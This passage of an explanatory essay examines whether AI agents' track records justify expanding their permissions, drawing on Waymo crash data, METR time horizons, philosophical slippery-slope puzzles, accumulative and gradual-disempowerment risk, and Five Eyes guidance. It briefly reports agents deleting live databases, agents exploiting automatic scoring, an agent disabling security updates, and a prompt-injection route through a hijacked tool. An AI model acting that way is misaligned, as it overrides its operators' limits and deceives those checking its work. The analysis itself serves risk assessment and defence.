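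The rule also works for periods of time. After one year without a failure, the highest plausible average is still about three failures a year, however many doses the assistant set. The utility may have good reasons to expect a much lower rate, but they have to come from something other than that year's record.

Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, are a real example. Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported no injuries in the company's first million miles without a human driver, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as three injury crashes per million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues later estimated that human drivers had 2.80 per million miles in the areas where Waymo drove. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 6 per cent chance of driving a million miles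 without an injury crash. Waymo's record was therefore encouraging but not quite enough to show that it was safer, and it took more driving to settle the question.

### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some computers must be far more reliable than a taxi. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe requirements for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, to confirm that a system meets this requirement, an engineer would have to watch it run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand identical copies running side by side, the test would take 340 years.

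*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lie near or beyond the limits of what engineers can do. More often than not, demonstrating that software meets such a requirement is harder than writing software that does.

Two NASA researchers reached the same conclusion at about the same time. They considered black-box tests, which take too long, and then methods that model the software's internal structure. For example, an engineer might have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three should almost never fail together. But to rely on that calculation, the engineer has to show that the failures are independent, which again takes more testing than anyone can do.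 Kim and colleagues found that different language models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that the problem applies to AI too.

The difficulty also appears in safety standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but another part describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate that way.

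Engineers have reasons besides its record to trust critical software. They have evidence about how they designed it, and they can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program never breaks a given rule. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so its owner has to rely more on its record. The owner can reduce that reliance by putting the strictest requirement on a simpler program, such as one that blocks extreme doses, because an engineer can check every line of it.

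### Average and dependable performance

Many claims about what AI agents can do concern tasks that they complete about half the time. The best-known measure comes from the non-profit METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the same measure for an 80 per cent success rate. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone.

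In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the AI critic Marcus, gives the model's 50 per cent horizon as about 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours. So the odds of success were even on 16-hour tasks and four to one on 4-hour tasks. If the odds kept rising in inverse proportion to task length, the model would reach 99 per cent reliability on tasks of about 10 minutes and 99.9 per cent on tasks of about one minute.

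That extrapolation is only a rough illustration. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be distorted by a few faulty ones. The gap between the two horizons also varies a lot. For Claude Opus 4.5, tested in December 2025 on an older set of tasks, the horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

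METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models can do nearly all of them. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR's results also show how a perfect record can mislead. METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose work fell in the first group would never see a failure, however often they used the agent. If they then gave it a task of similar length from the second group, it would fail every time. Repeated successes on familiar work are not independent trials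 of the new work.

Whether anyone notices a failure depends on how they check the work. METR mostly scores its tasks automatically, and human reviewers check runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR judged the agents' work as a whole, they scored substantially worse than under automatic scoring. A company that counts an agent's work as successful whenever it passes automatic tests will probably overlook some failures too.

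METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and criteria for success, and they mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's observation that very few of them are "punishing", so a mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. A plant operator or a bank cannot assume that its mistakes will be as recoverable.

Naam compares METR's benchmark with data that Google and OpenAI released on their employees' real use of AI. He estimates that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The benchmark's task times are longer partly because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times faster. But this doesn't explain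 the whole gap, so even a good benchmark result may be a poor guide to a different kind of work in the same field.

### How much of the record survives an update

When a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the new model may have fewer faults but also different ones. The agent's earlier record is then less relevant, though still useful.

Insurers have this problem with driverless cars. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so an insurer can base next year's prices on last year's claims. But each software release is a sudden change in the risk, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Actuaries deal with thin records by combining them:

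estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × average of comparable records

The weight *Z* is between 0 and 1 and rises as evidence accumulates. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. The weights for the areas were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented area's own record counted for less than half of its estimate. Combining the records also predicted crashes much better than treating each area alone, which suggests that experience carries over between areas. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and the data become very sparse once Jang divides them by software version as well as place.

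A utility could similarly discount an old model's record. Suppose the old model filed 50,000 maintenance orders without a failure and its replacement has filed 1,000. If the old orders count in full, the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.006 per cent. If they don't count at all, the bound is 0.3 per cent, about fifty times higher. If each old order counts as a tenth of a new one, the total is equivalent to 6,000 clean trials, and the bound is 0.05 per cent.

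Nobody has established how much to discount a language model agent's record after its model is updated. The utility could get a rough idea by checking how much the agent's failure rate changed after earlier updates. It could also run thousands of old requests through the new model and compare the results before letting it act. This would quickly replace some of the lost evidence, but only for the kinds of request in the utility's archive. Until then, the utility could reduce the agent's authority to match the remaining evidence.

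### Waymo's staged expansion

Waymo is the strongest case for expanding a system's permissions based on its record. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In Phoenix, it drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in the first year and 20.9 million in 2024. Austin and Atlanta followed, and Waymo reported a total of 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026.

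*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. It compares Waymo's crashes with police records for human drivers, matched by location, vehicle type and road type. Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag, and was not significantly worse in any of 11 crash types.

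*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It has not yet been peer-reviewed. The study compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same areas and years. The researchers read Waymo's crash reports and counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

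| Study | Type of crash | How much lower Waymo's rate was | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | Between vehicles at intersections, with an injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| The same | Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | All that a person would report to the police | 68% | 60–75% |
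| The same | Those with a non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

Waymo's own figures to June 2026 are similar. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that cause serious injury or death are rarer, but Waymo's cars were involved in about 3, where average drivers would have had about 58.

These results depend on how the comparisons were made. All of them leave out freeways, and the human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report also takes judgement. Still, the two research groups used different methods and both found large reductions.

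Waymo's case comes close to meeting the four premises. Driving in a new city is similar, though not identical, to driving in one where Waymo already operates. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the US government, so outsiders can count most of the failures that matter. Waymo changes its software often and usually combines data from all releases, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. However, it tests every release before using it. The record is also long enough to measure injuries.

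Each premise has limits even here. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but based on only two crashes. They caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, a former competitor, because it did not publish comparable mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operations in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that counting collisions leaves out other dangers, such as cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles.

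Waiting for more proof would also have had drawbacks. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, a regulator who had limited the company to a few thousand miles a year until it proved its cars were safe would have prevented it from collecting that proof, and some people would have been injured in crashes that Waymo's cars would have avoided.

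### Frequent harms and shared catastrophes

Waymo could learn from expansion because injury crashes are fairly frequent and each one harms a limited number of people. At three million miles a week, its cars would have about two injury crashes a week at their usual rate and about eleven at the human rate. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably notice within a few weeks and could withdraw the update. People would have been hurt, but no more than if humans had driven the same miles.

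Death rates are harder to measure. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million Waymo miles, but average human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been nearly three times the human rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. That is a reasonable substitute because the two share many causes, such as speeding.

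No such substitute exists for a fault that makes the whole fleet fail at once. If a bad update could disable the brakes on every car, the number of independent trials would be closer to the number of updates than to the number of miles. After 60 updates without such a fault, the upper bound on its probability would be 5 per cent per update, whether the cars had driven one million miles or 271 million. Expanding the fleet would add little to this evidence but would increase the number of cars that could crash together.

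The water utility has the same difficulty with the fault that would stop all forty of its permissions. In the earlier example, the fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. To show from experience alone that the chance is that low, the utility would need 30,000 years without the fault. A thousand utilities could collect that much experience in 30 years if their systems were independent. If they all used the same model and received its updates on the same day, they would have only about 30 years of evidence about a fault in those updates.

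## Does a series of acceptable steps lead to catastrophe?

A utility's own record cannot show that a rare shared failure is unlikely enough, so people who warn that gradual expansion ends in catastrophe have to rely partly on reasoning. So do people who think the warning is exaggerated. In numbered form, the warning runs as follows:

1. Each step benefits whoever takes it.
2. The steps continue.
3. Cumulative exposure grows faster than the reviews record.
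4. Nobody is responsible for the total.
5. Harm from a failure arrives sooner than people can withdraw the AI and do the work themselves.
6. A trigger, such as a bad update, a cyberattack or a war, makes many systems fail together.

The conclusion is a catastrophe, which here means a loss of power, water, payments or other essentials that kills many people or takes a country years to repair.

The first five premises establish only that a catastrophe is possible. If a large enough trigger comes once in 200 years on average, the chance that one arrives before somebody reduces the exposure is about 5 per cent if that takes ten years and about 22 per cent if it takes fifty. Even if a trigger arrives, people may contain the failure.

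The argument also needs all six premises to be true. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all six are true at only about 26 per cent. They are not independent, though, since exposure is more likely to go unrecorded if nobody is responsible for it. The premises also have to be true of the same systems. Coding agents gain permissions quickly and the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace, but those facts don't show that any one system has both problems.

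### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) invented a case in which a series of seemingly beneficial steps ends badly, yet it is hard to find the mistake. A woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body, with a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week the money seems worth taking. At the highest settings she is in agony and would give back all the money to return to zero.

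The self-torturer goes wrong by comparing each setting only with the one before, even though she has no rivals and nobody has hidden anything from her. Quinn thought most people resemble her in some way, and Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples of eating, smoking and idleness.

One reply is that if a thousand turns together do more harm than the money is worth, the average turn does more harm than $10,000 is worth, so at least some turns were bad deals. Elson illustrates this in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* with a version in which each payment is worth 5 points and the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The self-torturer should stop at setting 10, because the next turn would do more harm than its payment is worth. By setting 16 she is worse off than when she began.

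In real life she doesn't know these numbers, and her preferences may be too vague to determine them. Elson compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Some grain of sand makes the difference between a few grains and a heap, even though nobody can say which. Likewise, some turn of the dial is not worth taking, and she should stop somewhere in the uncertain middle. Elson admits that if she really cannot feel any single increase, it is still hard to see why she should refuse the money.

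Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think a pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is, so looking for the bad step can be a mistake. A writer who reads one more newspaper article will still finish her book, but she won't if she always reads one more. On their account, a self-torturer who wants a life without much pain must stop somewhere acceptable, and can rationally refuse an offer that would look worth taking in isolation.

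They also describe a case with no tipping point. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, the smoker faces the same choice each time. The water utility's forty permissions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, were like this. Only the managers' limit on total risk could separate the tenth permission from the eleventh.

The arithmetical reply seems correct but incomplete for AI permissions. If the total does more harm than good, at least one step added more harm than good, and its reviewer missed the harm because it fell outside the review. The tenth bond-holding firm took such a step. But a manager often knows only that the total is too high, and Tenenbaum and Raffman explain why that can be enough reason to refuse the next request.

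Quinn advised choosing a stopping point and keeping to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defended a similar plan, arguing that someone who abandons it can expect to continue all the way to the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person who planned to stop at 25 can go to 26, if 26 is also acceptable, and stop there. Their objection works for one person who can trust her later judgement, but it is less convincing for an organisation, where the manager who grants the twenty-sixth permission may have left before anybody asks for the twenty-seventh. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both approaches incomplete.

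Premise 1 is only that each step brings a local benefit larger than the harm the reviewer counts. An organisation could check this by measuring costs and errors before and after each step. If most steps brought no measurable gain, the premise would be false, and managers could refuse many of them without losing much.

### Slippery slopes with and without a mechanism

"If the utility lets the assistant file maintenance orders, it will end up letting the assistant run the plant" is a fallacy as it stands, because it gives no reason why the first decision would make the second more likely. Volokh (2003), a law professor, set out to supply such reasons in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, which examines how a law that someone supports can help bring about another that they oppose. In *Slippery Slope June*, his later online serialisation of the article, he stresses that this can happen in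 many different ways.

One step can lead to another by making it cheaper. A city may install street cameras that keep no permanent record, while voters may think a system that recognises faces and stores everything would be too expensive. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition and storage costs much less, and some of those voters change their minds. Similarly, the water utility made step 6 cheaper when it connected its assistant to live dosing data at step 5.

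Approving one step can also change people's attitudes toward the next. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people tend to assume the reasons for an existing rule are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. If a utility approved unsupervised maintenance orders because "the assistant has a good record", the next reviewer may take that approval as evidence that a good record is enough.

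A compromise can also fail because it is too much trouble to run. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of the obscenity exception to free-speech protection in American law. The Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the exception, partly because the test for obscenity is hard to apply. Approval prompts are a compromise of this kind, and Gusto's engineers were starting to switch them off.

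These mechanisms make later steps more likely but not certain. US Central Command had a reason to stop when its attack-planning software did poorly, and Amazon and Replit tightened access after their incidents. Fear of later steps can also do harm. Volokh's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes how taking only the first step may be the best outcome, but people who want that may reject the step because they expect the second to follow. A utility could lose years of useful dosing advice this way.

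Researchers could test whether steps continue by recording every permission change at a few hundred organisations over several years. Premise 2 would be doubtful if permissions narrowed or expired about as often as they widened. The case that one step leads to the next would be stronger if organisations that had taken an advisory step later removed human approval more often than similar organisations that had not.

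### Caution applied one step at a time

Exposure can grow beyond what the reviews account for because small risks add up, permissions combine and systems share faults. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains why a more cautious reviewer may not help.

Roughly, the precautionary principle forbids choosing a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. Applying it requires deciding whether "a policy" means one decision or a series. Vredenburgh draws on work by Johanna Thoma, who pointed out that each decision in a series may fall well below the threshold for likelihood of harm while the series as a whole exceeds it. Even a decision-maker who knows the threshold is near may see no reason to stop, because the threshold is vague and one more system doesn't seem to make the difference. Taken alone, the next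 AI system offers a large benefit for a tiny risk, so the principle is likely to favour adding each system even though it would forbid the series. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will apply the principle to the whole series, given how they have handled climate change.

She is writing about human extinction, but her reasoning applies equally to a utility. A manager who followed the seemingly strict rule of rejecting any permission with more than a 1 per cent chance of serious failure would still have approved all forty.

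Exposure does not have to grow with every step, since a permission may replace a more dangerous manual procedure or come with a limit that also protects other systems. An outside team could test premise 3 by adding up the losses listed in an organisation's reviews. It would then trace what the organisation's agents can reach and estimate the loss from one shared fault. If the two totals stayed close year after year, the reviews would be accounting for the organisation's exposure. A widening gap would support the premise.

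### The tyranny of small decisions

The self-torturer could end her problem by refusing to turn the dial. "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", a 1966 paper by the economist Alfred Kahn, describes people who had no such option. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example. In the 1950s a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much revenue and closed the line in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay.

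Each traveller had decided only how to make one journey, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted a railway at all. The railway, however, had to decide once whether to keep running. Kahn concluded that consumers can lose out because their individual choices are so narrow.

Dismay at the line's closure does not prove it was a mistake, because people often regret losing things they would not have paid to keep. Kahn proposed testing this by asking whether travellers would have pledged more each year in prepaid tickets than they actually spent. He believed they would, but he based this on what he himself would have paid. It is harder to dispute his more modest general claim that a hundred people who each make a small choice would not necessarily have voted for the combined result.

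A single utility that keeps expanding its AI's permissions is in the self-torturer's position, and its managers can solve the problem by looking at the whole series of steps. A thousand utilities that all adopt the most reliable model are in the travellers' position. A traveller who understood the problem in 1958 could have taken the train every week, and the line would still have closed. Similarly, a manager who sees the danger and chooses a slightly worse model makes her own plant less reliable and reduces the shared risk by about a thousandth. To reduce that risk substantially, someone has to decide for the group, or the utilities have to agree among themselves.

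The harm may also fall on people who had no say in the steps. The self-torturer alone suffers from her choices, but a bank's losses also fall on its customers, and a utility's on its neighbours.

Premise 4, "Nobody is responsible for the total", is too strong for some sectors. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that similar models could sell assets at the same time, though it still lacks the data to measure that danger. To test the premise in another sector, one could ask who can see the combined exposure, who can order a reduction, and whether they have ever ordered one. If one office can see the exposure and order a reduction, and has done so before, the premise is false in that sector.

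### Slow withdrawal and a sudden trigger

A utility can cancel an AI permission in seconds, but may need much longer to do the work another way. Suppose a water utility stops AI-controlled dosing after a fault and supplies customers from stored water that will last 12 hours. Nobody runs out if staff can start manual dosing in eight hours, but if they are out of practice and need two days, the city has no safe water for a day and a half. Premise 5 therefore depends on whether staff can take over before the harm begins. Each organisation could test this by switching off the assistant without warning staff, with a supervisor ready to step in, and timing how long they take. The premise is false wherever staff reliably take over in time.

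In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the most developed case that a weakened system is eventually hit by an event that makes it collapse. She contrasts two hypotheses. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt event caused by very advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, security failures, surveillance, the erosion of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. They need not come from a single AI system or be intended by anyone.

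Kasirzadeh attributes the decisive view to writers such as the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. But his book also discusses "risk factors", such as war between great powers, which make such a catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. So the two views may be closer than Kasirzadeh's contrast suggests.

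Vredenburgh accepts the distinction and illustrates its consequences with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system coped with shocks until cash fell below a tipping point. She infers that an accident may prompt less caution about accumulative risks than about decisive ones, because a fragile system can look sound until late. A halt in AI progress would not remove the danger either, since widespread use of existing systems could go on weakening institutions.

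The 2008 financial crisis is better evidence that harms can accumulate than that they can cause irreversible collapse. Millions of people lost their jobs, but banks and governments recovered. Kasirzadeh's argument requires damage that no rescue or repair could undo, and so far only scenarios support that possibility. A catastrophic failure of power, water or payment systems would require much less damage, so someone can accept the numbered argument and still doubt that the result would be existential.

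Triggers of some size do occur. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 was one, and most of the affected computers were working again within about a week. If similar shocks continue as AI spreads and recovery stays as quick, premise 6 will look weak as a route to catastrophe. Recovery that takes longer after each shock would be evidence of the declining resilience Kasirzadeh describes.

### Losing influence without any failure

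*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a bad outcome that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can bargain, strike, refuse or leave. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions have less reason to take account of what people want.

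Each decision to replace people with AI can make sense for whoever makes it, and those who hold back lose ground to competitors. The effects also spread between institutions. For example, a company that makes money with few workers can spend some of it on lobbying, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose most of their influence over society, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They consider this loss itself an existential catastrophe.

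| View | What does the damage | What people might notice beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | One abrupt event caused by very advanced AI | Possibly nothing |
| Accumulative | A trigger that strikes institutions already weakened by smaller disruptions | More disruptions, and longer recoveries |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that no longer need people | AI doing more of the work well, while people's objections have less effect |

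A sudden failure of many systems is obvious immediately, and a utility with trained operators can limit the damage. When people lose influence, however, the systems keep working. Operators might still know how to run the plant by hand, but nobody with authority would have a reason to ask them to. More reliable AI makes a sudden failure less likely, but it can also further reduce people's influence by giving organisations more reason to hand over the remaining decisions.

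One good reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have considerable political power. Another is that if people own the AI systems and keep their legal rights, they might live well from the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that rights last only while somebody enforces them, and that today's pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children's work. The argument also assumes that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including jobs in which customers may prefer a person. Evidence for the argument would include a long fall in workers' share of national income in the places where AI has replaced the most labour, and governments there ignoring public opinion more often without consequences. The argument would be much weaker if elections, courts and strikes continued to change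 decisions in those places.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would reject much of the numbered argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and organisations' adoption of the products. A hospital may take years to change how it works, even if the models available to it improve within months.

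They expect adoption to be slowest in safety-critical work, because mistakes there can do serious harm, complex models are hard to predict in new conditions, and regulators and courts can punish carelessness. They and colleagues examined about fifty tools that predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They also cite a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, it missed two thirds of cases. But the example also weakens their case, because hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool before outsiders discovered how badly it worked.

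Slow adoption gives people time to learn from small failures. Railway added a delay to deletions after PocketOS lost its database, and every other customer benefited. An industry that has a thousand small accidents and fixes the cause of each may be much safer than one that has waited for a perfect design. This is broadly how commercial aviation became safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, meaning the capacity to limit damage and recover, and expect controlling AI systems to become a growing share of people's work.

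A proper assessment also compares AI systems with how people do the work now. Operators misread gauges, traders enter the wrong number and tired drivers kill people. If Waymo's figures are a fair comparison, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Delaying such a system also hurts people, though they never learn that a different decision would have protected them. A utility that refuses every step keeps all the risks of its existing methods, including the risk that experienced operators retire and nobody replaces them.

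On this view, premises 2 and 3 are the weakest, because expansion stops when a step causes an accident, and reviews improve because of what the accident revealed. Vredenburgh's banks are the best counterexample, since regulators learned little from small failures while other banks could still cover for the ones that failed. People also can't learn from earlier accidents about a flaw that stays hidden until it affects a thousand utilities at once. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about how many dangerous flaws stay hidden that long.

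### What 2026 did to the adoption claim

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow has held up fairly well in the sectors where they would most expect it to. Public evidence from power grids and Finnish industrial networks mostly shows AI advising people, and only 2 per cent of the firms in the UK financial survey used agents with broad autonomy. Operators of water and nuclear plants disclose too little to test the claim there.

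The armed forces are the clearest exception. Project Maven took only nine years to go from tagging video to being used by every US combatant command. Targeting is highly safety-critical, but the fear of a faster opponent outweighed the usual reasons for delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation could account for this, because it depends on regulation, liability and the consequences of mistakes, which restrain an army at war much less than a hospital. If so, their forecast applies only to institutions under those restraints and is less general than it first appears.

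Fast adoption in software development does not contradict the claim, since few people would call a programmer's laptop safety-critical. But agents on such laptops have deleted live business records, and OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test. An organisation can be slow to adopt AI for its essential work and still be exposed through an office computer that nobody checked for risks to that work. Suppliers can also bypass slow adoption by changing a product's default settings. When Anthropic changed a default in August, many new users received a more autonomous agent without any organisation having decided to adopt one.

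The numbered argument depends only on steps continuing, so slow adoption would not refute it. But pace affects whether people learn enough between steps and whether they keep the skills to take over. Better evidence on pace should arrive soon. New York's utilities must now report on their AI twice a year, and the Bank of England and the FCA could repeat their survey with the same questions about agents. If the 2 per cent figure barely changes over several years while advisory uses grow, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the most important step, removing human approval. A jump to 20 per cent within a year or two would be strong evidence against them.

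## Gates inside an organisation

An organisation that keeps extending its AI's permissions can stop without anyone else's agreement. But most of its gates cover only the latest request, so its managers may not know when to stop. In 2026 government agencies and researchers proposed several gates that could help, although the researchers have tested theirs mainly in simulations.

### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

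The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other cybersecurity agencies, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. Together with Australia, these countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks: an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity.
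- Design and configuration risks: for example, a system checks a permission at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as switching off security updates because they interrupt a server it has to keep running.
- Structural risks: a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
- Accountability risks: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

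One of the agencies' scenarios shows how these risks combine. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

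The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy in each phase, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or pull back.

Applied strictly, the limit to low-risk tasks would have stopped the water utility before step 6, because treating drinking water is plainly sensitive. But it would not stop a utility from granting forty low-risk permissions, since the guidance doesn't limit their number or combined risk. The advice on phases is close to what the utility did. Like the Australian agency's July advice, it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It also doesn't specify whether to compare the new phase with the last one or with the original system.

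The agencies warn that different kinds of risk can interact unpredictably, and that the combined risks become harder to predict, observe and contain as agents gain authority. They say analysing each component separately is not enough, and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

An STPA team starts with a loss it wants to prevent, such as unsafe water reaching customers. It maps everything that can influence that outcome, then asks how each control action could become unsafe, for example by coming too late or relying on a false reading. At the utility, the team would ask who can change the dose limits, which could lead it to the saved password that the local reviews missed.

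The agencies list STPA among their measures against future risks but do not require it before an organisation moves to the next phase. An organisation that follows the advice on phases without such an analysis would probably repeat the problem, even though its credentials would be better protected.

### Minimum access with an expiry date

Under least privilege, the oldest of these gates, an agent gets only the access its task requires and loses it when the task ends. The agencies recommend replacing long-lived passwords and tokens with ones that expire when the task is complete. They also recommend that each agent have its own identity and that organisations regularly compare their register of approved agents with the agents actually running.

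This gate would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, because a token limited to the test copy could not have deleted the live database. Expiry also ends permissions that people forget about, because a permission continues only if someone asks to keep it.

Least privilege limits access to what a task needs, but it doesn't determine whether an agent should do the task. An agent that sets chemical doses needs permission to set them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change files throughout the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Narrower access would have protected the logs, but the agent could still have installed a harmful update everywhere.

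Expiry also creates work. If all forty of the utility's permissions lasted 90 days, staff would have to review about 160 renewals a year, or about three a week. They might soon renew everything without checking it. The utility could give short expiry dates to the permissions that could do the most harm and let the others run for a year.

### Bans on dangerous combinations

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes text from untrusted sources, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the owner should have another reliable check. The rule would prevent the earlier attack through the utility's email agent, because that attack needs all three properties.

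Managers can apply this rule quickly, but it protects mainly against planted instructions. The agents that deleted live databases at Replit and PocketOS did so without instructions from an attacker. They had access to sensitive systems and could change them, which the rule allows.

In *Bounded Agents*, the independent researcher Muruaga (2026) describes a more detailed version. A program outside the model records which kinds of action an agent has taken during a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, once the agent has either read a confidential file or sent an email outside the company, it can't do the other. The program can also block longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it and then sending the copy.

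Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can cause a forbidden outcome if two conditions hold. The list must include, for every such outcome, at least one pair of actions without which it cannot happen, and the program must check actions one at a time. The first condition is much harder to meet because somebody has to think of every dangerous outcome beforehand.

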